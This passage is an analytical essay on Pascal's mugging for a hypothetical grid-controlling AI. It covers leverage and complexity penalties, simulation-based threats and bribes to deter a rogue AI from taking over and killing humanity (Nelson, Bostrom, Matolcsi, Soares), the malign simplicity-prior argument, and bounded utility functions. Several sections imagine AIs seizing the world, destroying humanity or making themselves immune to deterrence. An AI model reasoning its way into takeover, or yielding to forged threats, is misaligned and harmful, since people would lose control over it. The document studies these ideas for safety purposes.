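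If the simplicity prior's penalty for complexity is added and the sender's story takes 100 bits to describe, each threat without evidence is worth about 10^-30 lives. Giving up a second of control would lose far more than that. The complexity penalty is also needed to make expected utilities converge. If the AI gives a probability of 1/N to saving N lives, for every N, each possibility adds one life to the total, which grows without limit. Those numbers can't be probabilities of separate possibilities, because their sum eventually passes 1. With both penalties, each possibility contributes at most k times its simplicity weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so the total is finite.

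### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious". The man pays five dollars while insisting that the chance of its doing any good is about 10^9 divided by 3^^^3. Yudkowsky thinks that if the sky opened, he would instead decide he had been wrong to give the stranger's story such a tiny prior probability. He would hand over the money and listen carefully to the stranger's views on estimating probabilities.

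He defends this by pointing out that nobody can foresee everything their beliefs imply. A mathematician might give a theorem a probability of one half, then see a lemma that makes it obvious and realise that her axioms had supported it all along. Similarly, somebody who gave a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then met evidence favouring it by ten billion to one shouldn't just raise the probability to 10^-90. Evidence that strong for a false claim should turn up about once in ten billion tries, so it is much more likely that the original estimate was a mistake or that the evidence is weaker than it looks.

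The stranger replies that if seeing the sky open would persuade the man, then by the ordinary rules of probability his present estimate can't be so tiny, and he should pay at once. Yudkowsky admits that refusing is logically incoherent, but thinks this is acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power. In his view, such a reasoner has to see the evidence, not just imagine it, before revising the prior.

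That seems right for a person, but it is dangerous for an AI with unbounded utility. Suppose the grid AI sees something astonishing, decides that its prior was wrong, and raises the probability of a threat to 10^(10^100) people to one in a million. The expected loss is then 10^(10^100 − 6) lives, and the AI will do anything the sender asks. The leverage penalty had limited the sender's power according to the strength of his evidence, and revising the prior removes that limit. The AI would need a rule for how far to revise, which Yudkowsky acknowledges is underspecified in his proposal.

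He still thought the combination of leverage and complexity penalties was the best prior he knew of for an AI. He first called the problem "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open".

### Objections to counting people

The sender could threaten one simulated person instead of many, by saying he will end a life that would otherwise last for 3^^^3 happy years. An AI that counts years of life rather than deaths would treat this as an enormous loss, and a penalty based on the number of people would hardly reduce the threat's probability. A participant in the online discussion *tactics against antipascal mugging* used a similar case, in which one person suffers with an intensity of 3^^^3, to object to a broader version of Hanson's idea. That version lowers the probability of any high-impact event whose consequences nobody has observed.

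Counting moments of experience instead of people deals with the case of a single, extremely long life. If that life contains 3^^^3 years, hardly any of them can contain a decision that settles the fate of all the others. Yudkowsky's own version of the penalty can count points in a network of causes and effects, which has much the same result. Very intense suffering is harder to deal with. If it needs a correspondingly large brain or computer, the penalty could count the parts of that brain or computer, but anyone who thinks a single small mind could suffer without limit would need a different penalty.

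Another objection is that the penalty may not apply to bystanders, since they have no power over the 3^^^3 people. A woman who overhears the stranger in the alley might then think his story fairly probable, while the man he is addressing, with the same evidence, thinks it almost impossible. But people who stand next to somebody with that much power are also extremely rare. If ten people witness each genuine offer, only about ten people in every N are witnesses, so a bystander should be nearly as sceptical as the man.

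This answer fails if the sender broadcasts his threat to everyone in the simulation. If the threat is genuine, all 10^30 simulated people see the broadcast, so being a witness is not unusual and they could reasonably take the threat seriously. The AI sees the same broadcast but must apply a penalty of 10^-30, because it would be the one deciding. It is odd for the hostages to believe the threat while the only agent who could save them dismisses it, although defenders could say that the AI has different evidence, since it knows which position it occupies.

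A more general complaint is that probabilities should describe the world and utilities should describe what an agent wants. If an AI makes bad choices because it cares without limit about the number of lives, its designers should change what it cares about. Teaching it that it can't have much influence would give it a false belief in order to correct its behaviour.

This would be decisive if the only reason for the penalty were to make the sums converge. But the counting argument doesn't depend on what anyone wants. It would apply equally to a being who was indifferent to all 10^30 people and only wondered whether it controlled them. Yudkowsky also looked for a reality in which both penalties would be literally correct. He suggested a multiverse in which every possible program gets a share of existence that halves with each extra bit of length, and divides that share among everything it contains.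 He called this share "magical reality fluid" to show how confused he was about it, and admitted that part of its appeal was that it made the sums converge.

The counting argument is also weaker if the number of people is infinite. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that everybody could then affect N others, for any N, since there would always be more people. Yudkowsky responds that if the problem appears only with infinity, the assumption of infinity may be mistaken. But the universe may be infinite, and it would be unfortunate if an AI's decision to give up the grid depended on the size of the universe.

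### Fake threats and costly evidence

Tomasik reaches a similar penalty by considering how many people would face false threats. A universe with room for someone to control N people probably also contains a number of people, roughly proportional to N, who face liars, pranks, hallucinations or dreams that seem just like a genuine threat. The chance of facing a genuine threat is then about k/N, where k is a constant. Tomasik counts copies of the agent, meaning any physical structures that receive the same inputs and make the same decision, so he doesn't have to treat "person" as a basic category.

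He thinks this also explains why the man in the alley should remain sceptical after the sky opens. Beings with enough computing power to run 10^(10^100) lives could easily stage such scenes for fun or to test their software. The blue fire would be good evidence that somebody controls the man's surroundings, but not that all those lives depend on his five dollars. The argument may help answer a threat to one very long life too, since a computer that could run that life could instead run enormous numbers of fake threats.

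The argument requires the number of fakes to rise in proportion to N, and nobody knows whether it would. If it rose more slowly, the sender could still succeed by naming a large enough number. Tomasik mainly wanted to know whether the same reasoning makes helping people now more important than influencing the far future. If most copies of us live in short simulations, our good deeds in the present happen many times, while only the few copies outside the simulations can affect a long future. In one of his rough calculations, the far future was still several orders of magnitude more important.

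In December 2017 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Yudkowsky that the leverage penalty is a crude hack and that the decision procedure should be changed instead. He too would refuse to pay until the sky opens, and then pay. Before that, anyone can make the claim without effort, so paying would attract liars, just as muggers carry guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint. Once the sky has opened, paying no longer encourages fraud, because nobody would go to so much trouble for five dollars.

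This is good advice about whom to pay, and it explains why evidence matters more than the number. But commenters pointed out that without a leverage penalty, the harm from attracting liars is trivial compared with even a tiny chance of saving 3^^^3 people. Mowshowitz replied that his decision is linked to those of similar agents in other worlds, so a bad policy could do equally large damage, and that he too may be inconsistent because he can't compute everything. He also conceded that his probability of a genuine offer has to be extremely low before he sees any evidence, which in effect brings back something like the penalty he wanted to avoid.

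His reasoning is also less reassuring for the grid AI than for a man in an alley. Control of a country's electricity is worth much more than five dollars, and the AI can observe the sky only through data from cameras, instruments and networks, all of which an intruder might be able to forge.

### Strong evidence of a real simulation

Suppose the sender gives evidence that his simulation exists and that the people in it will die unless the AI obeys. With only a leverage penalty, and k set at 1, obeying would save the following expected numbers of lives.

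| Evidence for the threat | 100,000 people | 10^30 people | 10^(10^100) people |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^9 to 1 | 99,990 | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| 10^40 to 1 | 100,000 | 10^30 | 10^40 |

The AI gives up 1,000 lives by obeying, so it hands over the grid once the evidence for the threat is slightly stronger than 1,000 to 1. For a threat to 100,000 people, the leverage penalty is only about 17 bits. The intruder in the data centre can overcome that by letting the AI see that he is at the controls, so the penalty offers no real protection against a credible threat.

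With evidence of 10^40 to 1, the AI would also be almost certain that the threat to 10^30 people was genuine. It would never believe the threat to 10^(10^100) people, but it would obey that sender too, even if this meant the loss of up to 10^40 lives.

The complexity penalty raises the amount of evidence required. If the sender's story takes 100 bits more to describe than the alternatives, he needs evidence of about 10^33 to 1, or 110 bits, before the AI will accept 1,000 deaths. He could supply this by correctly predicting 110 coin tosses, if the AI was sure he hadn't cheated.

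The AI could hardly rule out that someone has taken over its inputs and is forging everything it sees. If it gives this even a one-in-a-million chance, no display can favour the sender's story by more than about a million to one. Under the leverage penalty alone, evidence that strong would still make the AI obey. But if the sender's story is also at least ten bits more complex than the forgery, obeying would save fewer than 1,000 lives in expectation, and the AI refuses however impressive the display.

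Independent checks can reduce the chance of forgery. For the data centre, the AI could telephone the staff, ask the police to look, and compare the building's power use with what 100,000 digital people would need. But if the sender claims to run the AI's own world from outside, all of the AI's instruments are inside the world he claims to control. An AI with both penalties would probably refuse him even if he were telling the truth, and the people in his simulation would die.

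## When the AI may be inside the simulation (2007–2025)

A sender can tell the AI that it is a program in his simulation and threaten to shut down the AI itself unless it obeys. This can work even if the AI's goals give no weight to simulated people, as long as a shutdown would prevent it from achieving one of those goals. The probability that the AI is simulated need not be tiny. If someone runs three exact copies of an AI in simulated worlds, and neither the copies nor the original can tell which they are, each may reasonably assign a three in four probability to being a copy.

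### A promise to a hostile AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed, on a mailing list about advanced AI, using this kind of threat to protect humanity. He supposed that in 2040 somebody would create either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal is to calculate a number, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI would turn the whole Earth into computers for the calculation, killing everyone as a side effect.

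Nelson proposed announcing in advance what he would do if the friendly AI came first. In about 2050 he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI, with the goals, beliefs and observations the rogue AI would have had in 2040. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would shut it down before it could calculate C. If it made itself friendly and calculated C harmlessly, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read this promise on the internet and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy. Nelson thought the chance of deterring it was low but not zero.

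In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) points out that the rogue AI may not believe that Nelson will ever have a friendly AI to ask, or that a friendly AI could model it well enough.

The philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar puzzle about a human being in 2004. Dr Evil is in an impregnable battle station when his enemies send him a message. They have made a duplicate of him whose experiences are exactly like his, and they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson notes that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion, and guesses that Elga himself wouldn't give in.

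Elga's argument needs an indifference principle, under which someone who can't tell from their experiences which of several people they are should treat each possibility as equally likely. The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (2005) that such principles usually confuse risk, where the odds are known, with uncertainty, where they aren't. This is a fair criticism of assigning exactly equal probabilities, but an expected utility maximiser must still assign some probability to being a copy, and that probability doesn't have to be one half for the threat to succeed.

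### The break-even probability

In an online discussion of Nelson's idea, a commenter gave an example in which somebody simulates an agent solely to make the real agent cooperate. The payoffs are as follows.

| Choice | If the agent is real | If the agent is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −10 | +10 |
| Defect | +50 | −100 |

Let q be the probability that the agent is simulated. The two choices are worth:

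cooperating: −10(1 − q) + 10q = 20q − 10

defecting: 50(1 − q) − 100q = 50 − 150q

At even odds, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth −25, so the agent cooperates. The two options are worth the same when 170q = 60, so the break-even probability is 6/17, or about 35%. Limiting utility to between −1,000 and 1,000 wouldn't change this, because every payoff is well within that range.

The agent could discount simulated payoffs. If it counted them at a thousandth of their value, it would cooperate only if q was above about 99.8%. The simulator could still reach that figure by running 546 copies for each real agent. He could also make the punishment a thousand times worse, though a bounded utility function might prevent that.

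Whether the discount makes sense depends on what the agent wants. Another commenter said he would answer any such threat with "Bring on the torture!", because either he was real and nobody could hurt him, or he was a copy and would gladly suffer a little for the original, whose success was what mattered. A copy might well agree if it wanted something in the outside world. But Nelson's rogue AI only wants somebody to calculate C, which a computer inside a simulation can do as well as any other, so the copy loses something it values when Nelson shuts the simulation down.

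### Modest and insatiable goals

Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it anthropic capture. He thought an AI at an early stage might have good reason to suspect that it was simulated. Such an AI would use only a small part of one planet's resources, so a civilisation that had spread through space could run enormous numbers of AIs like it using a small fraction of its resources.

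In his view, the effect of this suspicion depends on whether a small amount of resources could satisfy the AI. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can achieve far more if its world is real. Suppose it thinks there is a 99.9% chance that it is simulated, but that it could take over 10^20 planets if it is not. The 0.1% chance that its world is real is then worth 10^17 planets in expectation. An offer of ten planets from the simulators would not persuade it to give up its plans, and it would act much as if it were certain that its world was real.

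An AI that wants only 45 virtual paperclips can get everything it wants inside a simulation. If it thinks it is probably in one, it will care mainly about what the simulators reward. Bostrom suggests that such an AI might not take over the world even if it could and would gain by doing so. He writes that "a mere line in the sand" might then restrain it better than a thick steel door, even if no simulator exists.

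A bounded utility function can make an AI easier to control in this way. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom describes an AI that values secret numbers, which its operators hand out as rewards. It gets 99% of its maximum utility from the first number, 99% of what is left from the second, and so on. He says that it would always cooperate if it had at least a 2% chance of losing the next number by rebelling and less than a 1% chance by cooperating. Because the AI has so little to gain beyond the next reward, it could change its behaviour over even a small chance that a simulator is watching.

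### Simulators in the simplicity prior

Nelson's threat works only if someone announces it, but in 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that an agent using a simplicity prior might give weight to simulators even if nobody sent it a message.

Christiano's argument starts with a short program that specifies a large universe with simple laws and runs it for a very long time. He thinks beings with preferences would probably appear somewhere in it and gradually come to control most of it. The program also reads a string of data from some place in that universe. The agent treats the program as one hypothesis about its own observations, and the string is what that hypothesis predicts. If the inhabitants work out where such programs are likely to read from, they can choose the prediction by writing whatever they like there.

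The inhabitants could reproduce the grid AI's instrument readings exactly for years, so that the hypothesis fitted all the evidence. They could then make the hypothesis predict a disaster unless the AI handed the grid to somebody they favoured. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay on the argument, gives Conway's Game of Life as an example of how simple the rules of such a universe can be. In that game, cells turn on and off by a few rules, and extremely complicated patterns can result.

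A hypothesis that contains a whole civilisation may be simple enough to matter, because its program doesn't have to describe the civilisation, which develops by itself. An ordinary hypothesis must also use bits to specify where in the universe the AI's data come from. The civilisation's inhabitants can work out for themselves which data are worth imitating, so their program may not need those bits.

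In one debate about the argument, both sides accepted that the outcome depends on the exact lengths of the programs. With the payoffs in the table, the agent cooperates if the simulators' program is as long as the ordinary one, which makes q one half, but defects if it is just one bit longer, which makes q one third.

The inhabitants may not find it worth the effort. They would have to search through possible universes for agents that use the prior to make important decisions, and share any influence with civilisations that want different things. They might prefer to spend their computing power on happy copies of themselves. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* questions whether anyone could understand the prior well enough to control it without having the power to use it directly. A commenter answered that such gaps between understanding and power are common, since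 some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others.

Christiano's argument shows that hypotheses about simulators aren't necessarily negligible under a simplicity prior. But it gives no reason to expect the simulators to agree on what the grid AI should do, and no real machine can run all the programs the prior covers.

### Paying the AI to spare humanity

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) revived Nelson's plan with larger rewards and milder penalties. He proposes that if humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its goals and settles much of the universe, it should spend a small part of its resources on simulating civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. Some of the simulated AIs would take over their worlds. Those that leave the humans on Earth alive and free, and bind themselves never to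 harm them, would receive ten planets in the real universe. Those that harm the humans would receive at most a server to run on.

The AI must bind itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it is real, it can go on to conquer the rest of the universe. It loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so sparing humanity pays whenever

10q > 1 − q,

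which means that q must be above 1/11, or about 9%. This gets round Bostrom's point about insatiable goals, because the simulators ask for very little and pay with planets outside the simulation. They couldn't use the same method to buy half the universe unless they had more than that to offer.

Matolcsi would ask more of an AI that wants only to survive. The simulators guarantee its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human goals. They let it survive with probability one half if it merely spares the humans, and at most one quarter if it harms them. Suppose the AI thinks handing over power would reduce its chance of survival by ten percentage points if its world were real. It should then hand over power, rather than merely spare the humans, if q is above one in six. This AI has bounded utility, since nothing is better for it than certain survival, and it gives up more than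 the paperclip maker does.

### The chance that humans will succeed

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, had argued in 2022 that people can't trick a superintelligent AI into mercy with simulations. His objections to plans like Matolcsi's partly concern how likely humanity is to have anything to offer the AI. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches where different things happen. If humanity needs 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, to win, the branches where it wins have a combined weight of about 1 in 4 × 10^22. Soares estimates that the winners could hardly get the losers a single star, even if they gave the AI all their matter.

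Matolcsi thinks Soares is asking about the wrong starting point. The AI's decision depends on how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, perhaps counting from 200 years ago, not on whether ours can still succeed now. If success is rare, the winners can run more simulations.

Soares also argues that the winners wouldn't know which AIs to simulate. If they must guess among 2^N plausible AIs, a program needs about N extra bits to specify any particular simulated AI. If N is 20, the AI would put the odds against being simulated at about a million to one, and the simulators would have to offer more than a million planets for each one they wanted to save.

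Matolcsi answers that a young AI can't tell which details of its world are typical of real ones. If humans succeed in half of all cases, and run two simulations of an AI takeover each time they succeed, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that knows only this should put q at two thirds. Learning the strength of gravity or the name of its maker shouldn't change that estimate if the AI doesn't know whether such facts are more common in reality or in simulations. Neither man persuaded the other, and both offered to bet $100 on the decision of a panel of judges.

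Soares's reply seems stronger for an ideal reasoner that can calculate which worlds the laws of physics produce, but Matolcsi wants to influence AIs with limited computing power, and for those his reply seems stronger.

### Rival simulators and convincing worlds

An AI that is almost certain it is simulated still has to guess what the simulators want. According to *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there is no particular reason to think the simulators would favour AIs that treat humans well. An alien simulator, for example, might be upset if the AI didn't kill the humans.

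Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that its simulators will give it ten planets for sparing humanity, a 27% chance that they will give it ten for destroying humanity, and a 43% chance that its world is real. Sparing humanity gains 10 × (0.30 − 0.27) = 0.3 planets in expectation and loses 0.43. The AI therefore destroys humanity even though it thinks it is probably simulated, because the opposing demands largely cancel, as they would under the compliance rule.

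Matolcsi thinks that few simulators would have as much reason to recreate this period as the descendants of people who lived through it. He published his promise partly so that an AI would read it and find the hypothesis more plausible. Turchin adds that an AI can spare humanity and change its mind later, but it can't undo killing everyone. This is a reason to wait if the AI loses little by waiting. Matolcsi accepts that it might lose more, since the quickest way to launch spacecraft could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. He cites Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. That is far more than ten planets, so the simulators might have to offer more.

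The simulations would also have to be convincing. *If Anyone Builds It* gives several ways for an AI to recognise the real world. It could make a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market and see whether a billion trades showing human intelligence follow within a day, which would be very hard to fake. It could also notice that its world has simple physical laws, a history that explains how people came to build the AI, and much more computing power than its own program needs.

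These tests would probably expose any simulation an AI company could build today. They are less useful against Matolcsi's simulators, who could put real living things on a distant planet under artificial stars, or interfere with the AI's senses and thoughts. Besides requiring computing power, a convincing world may contain conscious people, and shutting it down, as Nelson proposed, could kill them. Matolcsi wants the simulators to use actors or unconscious imitations of people where they can, and otherwise to provide an afterlife that leaves everyone glad to have existed.

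An AI that has seen little of the world is much easier to deceive. Someone who stole the grid AI's code and recordings of its data could run copies that saw the same readings the original had seen. That would make the threat credible without any claim about other universes.

### Protections against a simulator's threat

A bounded utility function limits how much a simulator can threaten or offer, but the AI still has an incentive to obey if the bound is above the payoffs involved. Ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't remove that incentive either, since Turchin thinks the chance of being simulated could be above one half. The leverage penalty may even strengthen it, because it lowers the probability an AI assigns to deciding the fate of enormous numbers of people. An AI about to take over a real universe would be in that position and a simulated copy would not, so the penalty makes the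 AI less confident that it is the original.

A policy of refusing can still work against simulators who respond to it. Suppose a simulator will create one copy of the agent in the table if he expects the agent to cooperate. A policy of cooperating then gives the original −10 and the copy 10, for a total of 0. If he would never copy an agent that defects, a policy of defecting gives the original 50 and leaves no copy to punish. If he creates and punishes the copy anyway with probability x, defecting has an expected value of 50 − 100x, which is better than cooperating when x is below one half.

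One participant in the discussion of Nelson's idea suggested that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. When Nelson simulated it, he would find that he couldn't deter it. Another participant worked out what would happen if he punished it anyway. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of calculating C if it is real and takes over the Earth, and a 90% chance if it cooperates. If q is the probability that it is in a simulation, ignoring the threat succeeds with probability 0.99 × (1 − q), which is better than 0.9 only when q is below about 9%.

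Matolcsi says that he isn't threatening anyone. A paperclip maker should be pleased that somebody might give its simulated copies ten planets, and it can have a policy of refusing blackmail and still accept a gift. Soares replies that an AI that cares about its copies' experiences might see the offer as a threat, because those copies would be better off if nobody had made it. The AI could also complicate the offer by conquering the universe, simulating its younger self many times and rewarding every copy. Matolcsi admits that he doesn't know how to reason about this.

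On the same page as his remarks on Elga, Nelson lists things that could make an AI "deterrence-proof", including an explicit assumption that its world is real and a goal that refers only to things outside any simulation. The assumption might be false, and the goal could be dangerous because an AI that came to believe its world was simulated would no longer care about anyone in it. A safer rule for the grid AI would be to act as it would if its world were real, however likely it thought it was to be in a simulation. A sender who claimed to be its simulator would then gain nothing by threatening to switch it off. But a hostile AI with the same rule would also ignore Nelson's promise and Matolcsi's ten planets.

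## Bounding the utility function (2017–2025)

The AI's designers could limit the stakes directly by bounding its utility function, as de Blanc recommended. The idea comes from gambling, where people knew about the problem with unlimited prizes long before computers existed.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli published an analysis of the St Petersburg gamble, in which a prize doubles with every coin toss until the coin lands heads. The expected winnings are infinite, yet he thought any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats. He argued that an extra ducat matters less to a rich man than to a poor one. If the utility of money is its logarithm, the gamble has a finite expected utility.

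This works only for those particular prizes. If the gamble pays 2^(2^n) ducats when the first heads comes on toss n, the logarithm of the prize doubles with each toss, and the expected utility is infinite again. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that a gamble like this exists for every unbounded utility function, however slowly the function grows.

The economist Robert Aumann argued that utilities should be bounded, according to Daniel Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. Suppose a man can have a long and happy life for certain. If his utility has no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, even 10^-100, there is a prize so good that he would give up that life for a gamble in which he wins the prize with that probability and otherwise dies. Aumann thought this very unreasonable.

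Lehmann replies that the argument doesn't rule out infinite utilities. If a long and happy life is infinitely good and nothing is better, no prize can tempt the man to gamble it away. But an AI built like this would be easy to control. Suppose its utility function made human extinction infinitely bad and nothing worse. Threats against 10^30 simulated people wouldn't sway it, but anyone who could raise the probability of extinction by 10^-1000 could make it give up the grid. The utility of the worst outcome therefore has to be finite.

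### The case against linear utility

In 2017 Alex Mennen argued that discussions of Pascal's mugging rely on the assumption that utility is linear, so that n copies of an inhabited planet are worth n times as much as one, whatever else exists. Mennen also argued that hardly anyone defends this assumption.

Linear utility is reasonable for small choices. Someone who can affect only a tiny part of what she cares about should pay about ten times as much to save 20,000 birds as to save 2,000, because a smooth utility curve is almost straight over a short stretch. The curve need not stay straight as far as 3^^^3 lives.

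Mennen's main example is a choice between two futures. In one, humanity is certain to become a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives. In the other, there is a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance that humanity dies out now. If utility is linear in the number of such people, the gamble has ten times the expected utility, but almost everyone would refuse it. The usual doubts about muggers don't apply, because a 10% chance isn't tiny and nobody is making an incredible claim.

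A second example concerns a single life. You can either live n more ordinary years or live the next year over and over, with your memory of it erased each time. If a life's value were the sum of its years' values, repeating any better-than-average year would be an improvement. Mennen expects nearly everyone to prefer the ordinary life, because people care how their experiences fit together.

These examples make a good case that human preferences aren't linear, but not that they are bounded. A logarithmic utility function is unbounded and also favours the certain 10^100 people, by 100 to about 10 if extinction counts as zero. Mennen argues for a bound from the mugging itself. If your utility function is unbounded above, then for any probability above zero, some outcome is good enough that you would give up five dollars for that chance of it. So someone who would refuse at some probability,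 however good the outcome, has a bounded utility function. Mennen thinks Yudkowsky's unease about the man who pays once the sky has opened shows that he has such a function, because with linear utility the payment is a bargain.

The inference holds for anyone who maximises expected utility, but people who refuse may not be doing that. A commenter on Alice Blair's *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), an essay defending bounded utility, describes a person who thinks saving a billion lives for certain is 1,000 times as good as saving a million for certain, yet gives almost no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the billion. Such a person could refuse because they heavily discount small chances, even though they put no limit on the value of lives.

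Mennen also argues that the leverage penalty is neither people's real reason for refusing the mugger nor a good one. Suppose the sky has opened, and the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth, some unlikely proposition X is also true. You might later bet a little on X if somebody offered you good enough odds. But if you still gave the mugger's story a chance of around 10^9 in 3^^^3, his remark could hardly have changed your estimate of X.

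The other objection applies to an AI that chooses its policy in advance. Suppose there are 3^^^3 copies of you, and a being with the mugger's powers will approach one of them without offering evidence and kill the rest unless that copy pays. The leverage penalty comes from how unlikely you are to be the copy he approaches. But if all the copies follow the same policy, it doesn't matter which one he picks. This story is extremely improbable, but its probability is still far greater than one in 3^^^3, so with linear utility the best policy is to pay. The leverage penalty might therefore not protect an updateless AI.

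A commenter on Mennen's argument gave a more theoretical reason for a bound. Leonard Savage proved a theorem similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but his also derives probabilities from the agent's preferences and covers infinite gambles. The utility functions it produces are always bounded.

### Christiano's impossibility results

Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) shows that three conditions on an agent's preferences conflict. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that it can rank every pair of options.

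- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. The agent would give up any of them for an even chance of the next, with a fixed baseline outcome if it loses.
- Dominance: if the agent replaces every prize in a gamble with something better, the whole gamble gets better.

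The same conflict arises when outcomes can get worse without limit. Suppose the grid AI, which counts every death equally, faces a gamble in which nobody dies with probability 1/2, three people die with probability 1/4, nine with probability 1/8, 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. It then replaces no deaths with an even chance of three or none, three deaths with an even chance of nine or none, and so on. Each replacement is worse than the original outcome, so by dominance the new gamble is worse than the old one.

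In the new gamble, each replacement leaves everyone alive half the time, so nobody dies with probability 1/2. Three people die with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, nine with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. This is the gamble the AI started with. The AI therefore ranks the gamble as worse than the same gamble, which violates antisymmetry.

If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, a weaker form of dominance is enough. It requires only that if every gamble in a mixture is better than some outcome, the mixture is too, and likewise for worse. Suppose a gamble saves one life with probability 1/2, kills three people with probability 1/4, saves nine with probability 1/8, kills 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. The first two outcomes together are worse than doing nothing, because saving one person is twice as likely as killing three, but only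 a third as important. The same is true of the third and fourth together, and of every later pair, so the gamble is bad. But one can also leave the first outcome, which is good, on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. Each of these pairs is better than doing nothing, so the gamble is also good.

Christiano thinks giving up unbounded utilities is by far the easiest way out, though he adds that people may not be able to choose what they care about. Yudkowsky, for instance, has written that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". One alternative is to treat infinitely good gambles as impossible to compare. An agent that did so might not care whether it had a 99% chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble and a 1% chance of a billion years of torture, or the reverse. For anyone committed to unbounded utility, Christiano suggests the more drastic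 step of no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

Several commenters questioned Christiano's assumption that the agent has preferences over every possible gamble. As with de Blanc's theorem, a prior that makes extreme outcomes improbable enough would avoid the conflict. Christiano answered that his own uncertainty about how many happy people exist already resembles the St Petersburg gamble. He had become dissatisfied with unbounded utilities after failing to get coherent estimates of the value of faster technological progress or the harm from an AI takeover.

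Blair begins with a different argument, the philosopher Vann McGee's proof that a bookmaker can exploit an agent with unbounded utility. The simplified version below depends on when a coin first lands heads.

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if heads first comes on toss 1 | 3 if on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if on toss 2 | 9 if on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 3 | 21 if on toss 4 | 1/16 |

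If the bets continue like this, each is worth accepting by itself, but an agent that accepts them all has a net loss of 1 once the coin lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss 3, for example, the agent wins 9 and loses 10. The stakes have to keep growing, so a bookmaker can't do this to an agent with bounded utility.

One objection is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. McGee answered that it would be surprising if being rational depended on having only finitely many choices to make. A commenter on Blair's essay compared the proof to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on, which seems to be plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms. Mathematicians accept that some sums don't converge, rather than concluding that there must be a largest integer.

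That comparison is fair, but an AI's utility function, unlike the integers, is something a designer can choose, so a bound is a reasonable way to avoid the contradictions. However, any finite bound avoids them, even one of 10^(10^100) lives, which would barely protect the grid AI.

### A worked example

Let the AI count the loss from N deaths as

B × (1 − e^(−N/B)),

where e is about 2.718 and B is the worst possible loss. When N is much smaller than B, the loss is almost exactly N. When N is much larger, the loss is almost exactly B. Suppose B is 10^12 lives and obeying costs 1,000 lives, as before.

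The loss from the deaths is at most 10^12, however many people the sender threatens. Obeying is worthwhile only if the difference in probability multiplied by 10^12 is more than 1,000, so no threat can succeed when the difference is below 10^-9. In the original grid example the difference was 10^-20, so obeying would save at most 10^-8 of a life in expectation. The AI therefore refuses whether the sender threatens 10^30 people or 3^^^^3.

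The AI still obeys a credible threat. Suppose the sender can show that he controls a simulation of 10^9 people, and obeying would lower the probability of their deaths by 0.01. Under the bound, a billion deaths count as about 999.5 million, so obeying saves about 10^7 lives in expectation and loses 1,000. The AI therefore hands over the grid, as it would without a bound.

The threshold of 10^-9 is what the AI loses by obeying, divided by B, so smaller demands are harder to resist. If five dollars could save a thousandth of a life, a stranger who asks the AI for five dollars succeeds at any difference above 10^-15, provided he threatens enough people.

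Haggling works less well than it did against the leverage penalty. Suppose the sender demands the grid for one second at a time, threatens a new group of 10^13 people each second, and has a 10^-13 chance of telling the truth about all of them. Obeying for one second loses about 0.012 lives and seems to save 0.1. But if the story is true, a single refusal brings the loss very close to its maximum, so the AI would have to obey all 86,400 times to prevent it, giving up 1,000 lives to save 0.1 in expectation. An AI that plans for the whole day therefore refuses the first demand.

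### Where to put the bound

A commenter asked Blair how anyone would decide where the bound lies. A bound low enough to matter in practice looks like indifference to the size of a disaster, while one as high as the numbers that need up-arrow notation is in practice the same as no bound. Blair put it far, but not wildly, above the value of the best future humanity can hope for.

For the grid AI there is some room between the two. The table keeps the cost of obeying at 1,000 lives.

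| Worst possible loss (B) | A threat can succeed only if the difference is above | Loss from the deaths of all 8 billion people on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 lives | about 0.095 | 10^4 |
| 10^10 lives | 10^-7 | 5.5 × 10^9 |
| 10^12 lives | 10^-9 | 8.0 × 10^9 |
| 10^30 lives | 10^-27 | 8.0 × 10^9 |

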